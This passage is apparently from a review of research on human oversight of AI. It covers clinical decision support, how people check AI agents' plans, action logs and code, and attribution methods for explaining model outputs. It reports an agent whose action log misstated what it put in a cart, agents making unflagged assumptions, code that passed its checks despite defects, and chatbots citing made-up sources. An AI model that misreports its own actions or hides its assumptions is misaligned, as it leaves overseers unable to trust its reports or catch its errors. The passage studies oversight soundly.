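The software estimates the uncertainty by filling in the missing test results many times with plausible values and measuring how much the predicted risk varies. It then repeats this for each test, treating that test's result as known. The benefit of test *i* is *U* − *U*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *U* is the present spread and *U*<sub>*i*</sub> is the average spread once the result is known. If the spread is now 12 percentage points, a test that would reduce it to 5 ranks above one that would reduce it to 9. When the real result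 arrives, the software recalculates the risk, so the prediction depends on which results the clinician chose to collect.

On past patient records, the model's AUC for predicting sepsis was 0.79 without any laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results that the software selected, and 0.90 with all of them. The same six clinicians then tried the prototype on data from ten past patients, in sessions of about 30 minutes. They said they liked the forecasts and the suggested tests, though one warned about too much information at once. The researchers did not measure whether the clinicians diagnosed sepsis faster or more accurately, and the clinicians were judging a prototype designed around their own wishes.

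Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that most "decision support" gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their judgement. They report no experiment of their own.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines how such help affects physicians' thinking. The 25 physicians in the study thought aloud as they chose treatments for complex sepsis cases. For one patient, the AI's display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw this, 12 considered giving them and 9 chose to. Only one of the 6 who worked on the case without AI considered them.

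For another patient, the display highlighted a history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan had shown none. This led four of the five physicians who saw it to look for further evidence, and they decided that the patient could tolerate more fluid. They couldn't correct the entry and have a recommendation recomputed. The study did not score the treatments, so we can't tell whether these influences improved them.

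### Sepsis advice and the quality of decisions

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an AI that finds 100 similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done, but the advantage shrank or disappeared in some kinds of complex cases.

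The experiment used six complex cases. Each of 228 US critical care physicians decided on four to six of them, with no AI advice on one chosen at random. For each patient, they chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids, diuretics and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every option without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers counted the top-rated options as optimal. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice:

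| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The researchers had expected the two less direct formats to leave physicians more room to reason, but the single recommendation had the best result, significantly better than listing options to avoid. No format differed significantly from having no advice, so the rise from 47.1% to 56.3% could be due to chance.

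The experiment shows that vaguer advice about the final decision doesn't necessarily improve reasoning. It didn't test help with the steps before that decision, so it doesn't contradict the clinicians who tried SepsisLab. All three formats named final treatments, and none suggested a laboratory test or showed how the patient's risk might develop.

The physicians did much better than the recommendations because they often adapted them, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the vasopressors. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of their choices were one step away from it, compared with 25.5% for physicians without advice. When the recommendation was good, the figures were 21.3% with advice and 48.7% without. When the recommendation was poor, treatments one step away were also far more likely to be optimal than those further away.

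One drawback was that physicians chose the recommended treatment itself more often (in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without advice), and the increase was not clearly larger when the recommendation was good. The adapted treatments may also have succeeded partly because of which cases were chosen. There were only six patients, and their best treatments may happen to have been close to the recommended ones. Physicians who made the same small changes would do worse in cases where the best treatment was further from the recommendation.

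## Plans and action records of AI agents

Checking three invoice lines is quick, but an agent that works for an hour may leave a record of two hundred steps. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to account for the missing 312 euros, which are missing because the firm paid a supplier twice. The agent finds the second payment, assumes an invoice has gone missing, and records a purchase of 312 euros. The books now match the bank, so the result looks right, but nobody asks the supplier for the money back.

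### What an agent can show

Most of the usual displays appear in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used it to study how people check an agent's work. Before the agent starts, the user can edit its plan. While it works, the user can watch the browser, take over the controls, and read a log of its actions. It asks for approval before doing anything it can't undo. At the end it gives an answer with a summary, and the log stays available with screenshots. Some newer designs also list the assumptions behind the answer.

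For the missing 312 euros, the displays might look like this:

| When | Display | What the bookkeeper sees |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Editable plan | "Match payments to invoices, then record anything missing" |
| During | Live view | The bank's website, scrolling past |
| During | Request for approval | "Record a purchase of 312 euros?" |
| During and after | Log of actions | 200 entries, one of them the new purchase |
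| After | Summary | "Found an unrecorded payment and corrected the books" |
| After | Stated assumptions | "The payment was for a purchase whose invoice is missing" |

The table is accurate except for the assumption, which is also the only entry she could use to decide what to check. The request for approval comes at the right moment, but she will probably say yes unless she wonders why the purchase wasn't already in the books.

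In 2014, Jessie Chen and others at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model that sorts such information into three levels for people who supervise robots and other autonomous systems. Level 1 covers the agent's goals, plans and current actions. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it is working under. Level 3 covers the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are. The levels follow an earlier account of situation awareness, in which a person notices what is happening, understands it and anticipates what comes next.

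Action logs and live views are mostly level 1, and a stated assumption is level 2. A forecast that the books will balance is level 3, where agents' overconfidence is a problem. The model is a useful checklist of what a supervisor might need to know, but it doesn't establish how much of this she can take in or whether she will notice errors in it.

### Editing the plan and approving each step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much it helps to involve people before and during an agent's work. The 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting alarms. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now long out of date, and carried out the tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit its plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the agent's original plans were good and three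 were flawed.

The table shows how often the agent ended up with the right result:

| What people could change | All six tasks | Currency exchange | Alarms | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Actions | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Plan and actions | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step. The agent therefore always missed a transaction unless someone split the step, and most people who could have split it didn't. The alarm plan was correct, and people who edited plans made the result worse. The trip plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. People who could correct the agent's actions sometimes caught this.

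Neither kind of involvement consistently improved results across the six tasks. As with the bookkeeper's corrections to invoice totals, the benefit depends on how many errors people fix and how many correct steps they spoil. Participants who were more involved also reported a higher workload and less confidence. A current agent would probably write better plans for these tasks, so people would have fewer errors to fix and more correct steps they could spoil.

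He and colleagues had hoped that involvement would at least help people judge when to trust the agent. They asked participants whether carrying out the plan would give the right result, and counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. About half of the answers were calibrated in every group. For imperfect plans, only 3% to 27% were, because most people trusted them. Participants found the plans clear and logical, and one wrote that there was no room for improvement.

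This measure is a little too strict. One imperfect plan, for paying off a credit card, still led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so people had some reason to trust it. But the currency plan never worked without editing, and at least 73% of people in every group trusted it too.

### Finding errors in a finished run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once, so they would have to leave runs unattended and come back to them. They asked it to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect a website's tuna appetisers in a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

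Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical problems, people and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations wrong. The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

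The failed pizza order shows that an agent's log can also be wrong. The participant had added side dishes, and according to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. The log was the agent's own account of what it had done, which the participant could have checked in the browser.

Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Some changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing partial results, or decided that a list missing a recipe was good enough. Even a very accurate agent would need some review in such cases, because the user hasn't fully decided what counts as right.

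The second study tried three shorter displays, each with links to highlighted screenshots:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to the evidence.
- A specification listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged answers the agent had already produced. For each display, they saw two wrong answers and one right one, and they could always open the full log.

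| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgement. Participants did best with the specification, but they took longest with it and went back to the full log more often. However, each display had its own three tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants liked the full log least overall, but the eight who ranked the displays for checking put it first on average. They apparently wanted its detail without reading all of it.

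### A faster interface that didn't catch more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand, following the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green tick.

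Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary log. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5. The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

When people correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface instead of 271 (*g* = −0.65). The confidence interval for this effect includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. Across all answers, people were only 12 seconds faster (*g* = −0.29).

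Accuracy rose only slightly with the new interface (*g* = 0.18), from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. Calculating from the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements were on right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary log.

The new interface did make people more confident. When they missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.6 with the ordinary log and 4.8 with the new interface (*g* = 0.85). When they caught one, it was 3.5 and 4.2. With the new interface, people were on average more confident about the errors they had missed than about those they had caught. People missed only 11 errors in each condition, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, it matters outside the laboratory, because someone who feels sure is less likely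 to ask a colleague or take a second look.

### Why a reasonable process is misleading

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But "open the aquarium's website, find the prices, multiply by the number of visits" is a sensible process even if the agent reads the wrong price. A flowchart shows these steps but not the price, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with it.

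How much a reasonable process should reassure someone depends on how often wrong answers also come from one. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent is right in 70% of jobs, and its process looks reasonable in 90% of the jobs it gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. After seeing a reasonable process, she should put the chance that the answer is right at:

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 72%

That is only slightly more than the 70% she started with. If only 20% of the wrong jobs looked reasonable, the figure would be 91%. Language models are good at producing sensible plans, so the first case is probably more realistic for many agents.

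Supporting evidence can mislead in the same way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they could see a source for every point they thought of checking. But the agent had chosen those sources, and the screen didn't show the better ones it had never opened. People also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The green ticks may have made this worse by making the agent's own claims look independently checked.

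Leaving the process out also has drawbacks. Participants used the process to find real errors, such as a criterion the agent had skipped, and they felt lost when a display separated the results from the steps behind them.

### Code that passes the checks

Programmers might do better, since they can run the agent's work and see what happens. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

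Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Allowing for time spent, they typed and moved the mouse about as much on code with silent defects as on correct code.

Most of them did check the code. The table shows how far they got on the 71 tasks with silent defects:

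| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The biggest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a programmer has to ask what could be wrong with the code.

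More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Their checks became better targeted, though not more frequent. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

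A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, people will give a mostly reliable agent little scrutiny, because nearly every error will follow a run of successes.

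### Taking part in the decisions

All of these programmers and most of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants looked for errors in work the agent had already done. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too late, because an early mistake is by then hidden in the result and the user has to infer the agent's reasoning from the outcome. They conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards is no substitute.

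Pista, an AI agent, works in Microsoft Excel and pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees the reason for the step, the formula and the cells it uses. If one formula fills 500 cells, she can check the formula once. She can also correct a single step. The agent then redoes the steps that depend on it and keeps the old version for comparison.

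This would help the bookkeeper. When the agent records a purchase of 312 euros, she could ask why there is no invoice and find the double payment before the agent's later steps rely on the mistake.

Sixteen people tried Pista and a comparison agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. With Pista, participants explained more fully what the agent had done, gave instructions about half as long, and found slightly more problems per session (2.12 compared with 1.75). Twelve of the 16 felt more ownership of the result.

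But the finished spreadsheets were hardly better. Participants completed 53% of the required parts with Pista and 50% with the comparison agent. With 16 people and widely spread scores, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 24 percentage points in favour of the comparison agent to 30 in favour of Pista. The experiment therefore doesn't show a large benefit, but can't rule one out. Nearly all participants were also young and used to language models, and 12 were graduate students.

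The claim that Pista's users caught errors they would have missed in a later review rests on what they said in interviews. One participant also said they did not need to check as thoroughly when they trusted Pista more. Sabouri and colleagues present this as a benefit of trust, but given the results on confidence in the Magentic-UI study, it could just as well be a risk.

The experiment's main weakness is that it compared Pista with an agent that offered only a summary of its changes. It showed that people understand more when they follow the steps than when they read a summary, but it did not test Pista against a good tool for reviewing finished work.

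### Better review after the work

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested such a tool. Their software turns a finished run into a graph of connected steps. Users can open each step to see its inputs and outputs, and can run it again. Twenty regular users of agents judged finished tasks, such as sorting news articles or screening job applicants. In some sessions they had this graph, and in others they had only the final files and the chat window, which listed the completed steps.

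Participants judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it, a significant difference. This is evidence that improving later review can help. However, every run contained an error, so someone who rejected every run would have got a perfect score. The experiment can't show whether the graph also made people reject good work.

The type of error probably explains much of the apparent conflict between this result and the flowchart's poor results in the Magentic-UI study. When the agent had sent two groups of articles to the wrong places, the graph showed the wrong connections, and correct judgements rose from one of six to five of six. When it had failed to write part of a book list to a third sheet, a branch was visibly missing. But when it had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe, the graph showed nothing unusual, and correct judgements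 rose only from two of six to three of six.

How people used the graph also mattered. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions where they compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request. They were right in only 1 of the 10 sessions where they looked at the output alone, and in neither of the two where they looked at the graph alone. People who compare sources may just be more careful, but the pattern fits the programming study, where checks helped only if they could expose the actual defect.

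A graph would show the bookkeeper a step called "record missing purchase", which looks normal. She would find the double payment only by opening that step and comparing it with the supplier's earlier invoices.

### What taking part costs

An agent that pauses at every decision takes up the time it was meant to save. Eight of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to do other things while the agent worked. Wu and colleagues cite research in which software developers seldom monitored coding agents live and mostly reviewed the work afterwards. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who watched most of an agent's actions and found that this took several times longer than doing the job without the agent.

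Whether it is worth taking part depends on how often the agent makes a mistake (*q*), how much more likely the person is to catch it by taking part (*d*), what a missed mistake costs (*L*) and what the extra time costs (*T*). Taking part pays if:

*q* · *d* · *L* > *T*

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent makes a mistake in 30% of such jobs, and taking part raises her chance of catching it by 20 percentage points. If the extra twenty minutes cost the firm 10 euros, taking part is worthwhile when a missed mistake costs more than 10 / (0.3 × 0.2), or about 167 euros. A mistake of 312 euros is above that threshold. If a better agent makes a mistake in only 10% of jobs, the threshold rises to 500 euros, and she would do better to review the result afterwards. The formula leaves out the chance that she spoils a correct step, which would raise the threshold further.

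No one can yet fill in these numbers for Pista, because Sabouri and colleagues don't report how long the tasks took with each agent, and their accuracy figures are too imprecise to estimate *d*.

People have the most reason to step in early when an action can't be undone. If an agent has sent a payment to the wrong account, someone reviewing it an hour later may find the error but be unable to recover the money. A mistake in a draft spreadsheet is only slightly harder to fix later, unless many steps depend on it. It therefore makes sense for an agent to ask for approval before irreversible actions and leave most other steps for later review, as Magentic-UI does.

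Such requests need to give the user enough information to decide. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about different agent failures, and the failures they rated as more severe were also those they considered harder to notice. These are opinions, not measured detection rates, but they suggest that an agent can't rely on its user to notice what is wrong with a serious step. A bookkeeper could easily approve the request "Record a purchase of 312 euros?", but would have more reason to stop if it added that there was no invoice and that the same supplier had received 312 euros a week earlier.

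## Tracing an answer to inputs, examples and internal parts

An agent leaves a record of its steps, but many AI systems return only a score, such as a fraud risk of 0.70 for one of the bookkeeper's invoices. A reasoning attribution can trace that score to features of the invoice, earlier invoices, passages in a language model's prompt, or parts inside the model. All these methods probe or analyse the model from outside, rather than relying on the reasons the AI writes itself.

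### Dividing a score among features

Suppose two things about the invoice are unusual: the amount doesn't match the order, and the supplier is new. The AI's score depends on which of these features are present:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Mismatched amount | 0.40 |
| New supplier | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Together, the mismatched amount and the new supplier raise the score by 0.60, but each one's share depends on which we add first. If we start with the amount, it adds 0.30 and the supplier adds another 0.30. If we start with the supplier, it adds 0.10 and the amount then adds 0.50. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains of a game among its players, which amounts to averaging each player's contribution over all possible orders. The Shapley value of the mismatched amount is (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.40, and that of the new supplier is (0.30 +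 0.10) / 2 = 0.20.

With *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! · (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

*S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, which is one half for both sets in the example. The second bracket is how much the score changes when *i* is added to *S*.

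The shares always add up to the total change, here 0.60. Features that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the score gets zero. Computing the shares exactly requires all 2<sup>*d*</sup> combinations of *d* features, which is more than a million for 20 features. Popular software such as KernelSHAP therefore estimates the shares from a sample of combinations.

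A Shapley value describes how the AI scored a case, but it doesn't show whether the scoring is right. If the AI has learned to be too suspicious of new suppliers, then 0.20 accurately measures how much the supplier being new added to the score, even though it should have added less.

### What it means for a feature to be missing

To find the score without the mismatched amount, the software has to replace that amount with something else. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of doing this. One sets missing features to zero, another uses averages, and others take values from past cases. All eight use the same formula, but they can give quite different explanations of the same score.

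Imagine an AI that gives 0.70 to any invoice with a new bank account and 0.10 to all others, and ignores everything else. One invoice in ten has a new account, and these are exactly the invoices from new suppliers. Before we know anything about an invoice, its expected score is 0.16. For an invoice with a new account from a new supplier, two of the methods would divide the remaining 0.54 as follows:

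| How the software fills in missing features | New account | New supplier |
|---|---|---|
| With values from any past invoice | 0.54 | 0 |
| With values from past invoices that match the known features | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The first method gives the supplier no credit because the AI never uses that feature. The second gives it half the credit because anyone who knows that the supplier is new can infer that the account is also new and predict the score of 0.70. Researchers describe the first as "true to the model" and the second as "true to the data". Both calculations are sound, but if the bookkeeper wants to know which features the AI used, she needs the first.

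### Local approximations and heatmaps

LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the invoice and records the AI's score for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these scores and presents the weights as the explanation. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, call this a surrogate method because a simple model stands in for the complicated one. The weights hold only for invoices similar to this one. For example, a mismatched amount may matter a lot for a new supplier but hardly at all for one that has sent invoices for years.

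For images, the usual display is a heatmap, which colours the areas that most affected the prediction. Some methods cover one patch at a time and measure how much the prediction changes. Grad-CAM, the most common method in medical imaging studies, uses a late layer of the neural network that still roughly preserves the layout of the image. It weights the activity in that layer by how much a change in it would affect the prediction, and lays the result over the image.

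A heatmap marks a place without showing what the AI found there. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, a 2022 study of lung cancer screening, radiologists labelled what they saw in 41 highlighted areas, such as a vessel or a nodule. Only 5 areas got the same main label from every radiologist who labelled them.

### Similar cases and training examples

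Software can also explain a flag by showing similar past invoices and whether they turned out to be fraudulent. If four of the five most similar invoices were fraudulent, the bookkeeper has some evidence that the new one is too. But the examples explain the AI's answer only loosely, because the software chooses them by some measure of similarity and the AI may have relied on something else.

A counterfactual example shows a small change that would alter the answer. Suppose the AI flags every invoice that scores at least 0.30. This invoice would score 0.20 and not be flagged if its amount matched, but it would still be flagged, with a score of 0.40, if its supplier were familiar instead. The bookkeeper therefore knows to look into the amount first.

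Influence methods try to identify which training examples produced the answer. The direct way is to leave out one example, train the model again and see how the score changes. Doing this for every example would take far too long, so influence functions estimate the change mathematically. The most influential invoice might be one that someone wrongly labelled as fraud years ago. Knowing this is useful to a developer who can correct the label and retrain the model, but the bookkeeper can do neither.

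Examples may help people more than highlighted features do. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and others in which only examples improved performance.

### Passages in a prompt

A language model might read a supplier's contract and several emails, then tell the bookkeeper that she is entitled to a 5% discount. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a way to find the sentences that led to such an answer:

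1. Remove a random selection of sentences from the prompt and record how likely the model would be to give the same answer. Repeat this with other selections.
2. Fit a weighted sum that predicts this likelihood, on a log-odds scale, from which sentences were left in. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter.
3. Use the weights as attribution scores.

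In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random selections were enough. Removing each sentence separately would have taken 98.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that caused an answer from sentences that support it. Suppose the contract mentions a 5% surcharge and the model misreads it as a discount. No sentence supports the answer, so a search for supporting evidence might find nothing. ContextCite should point to the sentence about the surcharge, and the bookkeeper would see the mistake on reading it.

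Chatbots' citations often fail to show support for their answers. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that earlier research found made-up citations at rates of 11% to 57% in commercial models. Even a real source may have had little to do with the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined the inner workings of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that whether the model added a citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document. Research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that sources make people more confident, but people often don't open them.

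In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw passages found by a search tool checked an AI's answers faster than people who had the whole document, with comparable accuracy. The tool gave them the text they needed to judge the answers themselves, but didn't identify what the AI had used.

### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a sentence that supports the answer has little effect if the model would have given the same answer without it. Suppose the bookkeeper's prompt includes a tax leaflet that gives Germany's standard rate of value added tax as 19%. Most language models learned this rate in training, so the answer stays the same without the leaflet, and the leaflet gets a score close to zero. She could easily misread that score as meaning that nothing in the prompt supports the 19%.

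Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods for this problem. They trained three language models further on a collection of documents, then asked them cybersecurity questions with six passages in the prompt, three of them from that collection. If the methods measured how well a passage supports the answer, they should have ranked the passages similarly before and after the extra training. The overlap between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

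Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to identify which passages contained material the models had already learned. The methods were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A low score therefore doesn't distinguish an irrelevant passage from one whose content the model had already learned.

### Graphs of what happens inside a model

Attribution graphs trace an answer through a language model's internal calculations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic therefore trained substitutes for parts of a model, built from features that are easier to interpret. They call the model with these parts swapped in a "replacement model". The graph shows which of its features were active and how strongly each one contributed to the next.

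If the bookkeeper asks which tax rate applies to a supplier in Lyon, the graph might show a feature for Lyon contributing to one for France, which in turn contributes to the answer "20%". The graph describes the replacement model, so the original model may work differently. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, treats the graphs as a source of hypotheses to test by intervening in the model. In this example, researchers could suppress the feature for France, activate one for Germany and see whether the answer changes to 19%.

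So far the graphs are a tool for researchers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) says that most of them have too many nodes to interpret by hand, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label the features because people take so long to do it. No published trial appears to have shown that people who use an AI for their work make better decisions after seeing its attribution graphs. Even a short, well-labelled graph might not help the bookkeeper much, because she could look up the French tax rate faster than she could read the graph.

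### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

An attribution is faithful if it matches what produced the output. The usual test is to remove or change whatever got the most credit and measure how much the output changes. For the flagged invoice, correcting the amount lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.20, while replacing the new supplier with a familiar one lowers it only to 0.40. An explanation that ranks the amount as most important therefore passes this test.

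The test also shows why two sound methods can give different numbers. Removing only the amount lowers the score by 0.50, and removing only the supplier lowers it by 0.30. These add up to 0.80, although the two features together raised the score by only 0.60, because each removal also takes away the extra suspicion from the combination. The Shapley values, 0.40 and 0.20, split that extra suspicion evenly. The bookkeeper should use 0.50 if she wants to know how much the score would fall if the amount turned out to be right, and 0.40 if she wants to divide the whole score between the features.

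Removal tests can miss evidence that appears twice. If two emails both mention the discount, deleting either one alone doesn't change the answer, so both score zero. Trinh and colleagues therefore also test whether the top passages are enough on their own. With one method and their largest model, the top three passages alone recovered the prompt's whole gain in accuracy. Removing them lost only 44% of that gain, presumably because the other passages contained some of the same information.

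Which method scores best often depends on the test. Trinh and colleagues point out that tests that remove text favour methods that also remove text. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured how quickly the AI's uncertainty rose as they removed the features given the most credit, and how quickly it fell as they put them back. The variant that set missing features to zero did best when features were removed, but a different variant did best when they were put back.

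A faithful attribution is also specific to one model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that classifiers with similar accuracy can rank the same features quite differently. This matters if a vendor won't let anyone probe its model and a firm using it tries to explain the results with an open model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that pairs of language models agreed less on which sentences mattered than on the answers.

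### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

The strongest evidence that attributions help people comes from two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In both, experts did realistic work with an AI. Half saw only the AI's score from 0 to 100, and the other half also saw a heatmap.

In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. They had 35 minutes and could compare each image with a picture of a faultless board. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest x-rays, 7 of which contained at least one.

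| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right AI answers accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on faulty cases and accuracy on faultless ones, so the few defective boards count as much as the many good ones. It rose significantly in both settings, by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 in radiology, and people took no longer. Almost three-quarters of the factory workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%. This is called complementary performance, and the effect was larger than those reported in most experiments in this field.

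The heatmaps raised both the agreement rate and the recovery rate in the factory, but only the agreement rate in radiology. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the x-rays with lesions, so the improvement came from the heatmap group raising fewer false alarms.

The figures for wrong answers come from very few images. Going by its published accuracy, the AI made five mistakes on the 200 circuit boards and five on the 50 x-rays. The factory workers' 96.9% therefore shows that they handled five images well, which is weak evidence about how they would handle other errors.

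How radiologists compare with the AI also depends on the measure. On x-rays, radiologists with heatmaps had a slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI's 82.2%. But the share of correct answers, calculated from the same averages, was about 79% for radiologists with heatmaps, 71% without them and 90% for the AI alone. The AI still missed two of the seven x-rays with lesions. Missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so radiologists have good reason not to aim for the highest share of correct answers.

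### Trials where attributions added little

Other experiments with experts have found smaller benefits or none. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 31 medical geneticists to see an AI's predictions with or without heatmaps. The geneticists diagnosed genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of children's faces, first on their own and then with the AI. The AI was wrong on six of the photographs. When it was right, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points without heatmaps and 15 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by about 21 points in both groups.

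When the AI was wrong, the geneticists' confidence fell more with heatmaps than without. Sümer and colleagues take this as a sign of more critical evaluation, but the geneticists were misled just as often, so any extra doubt didn't lead to better diagnoses.

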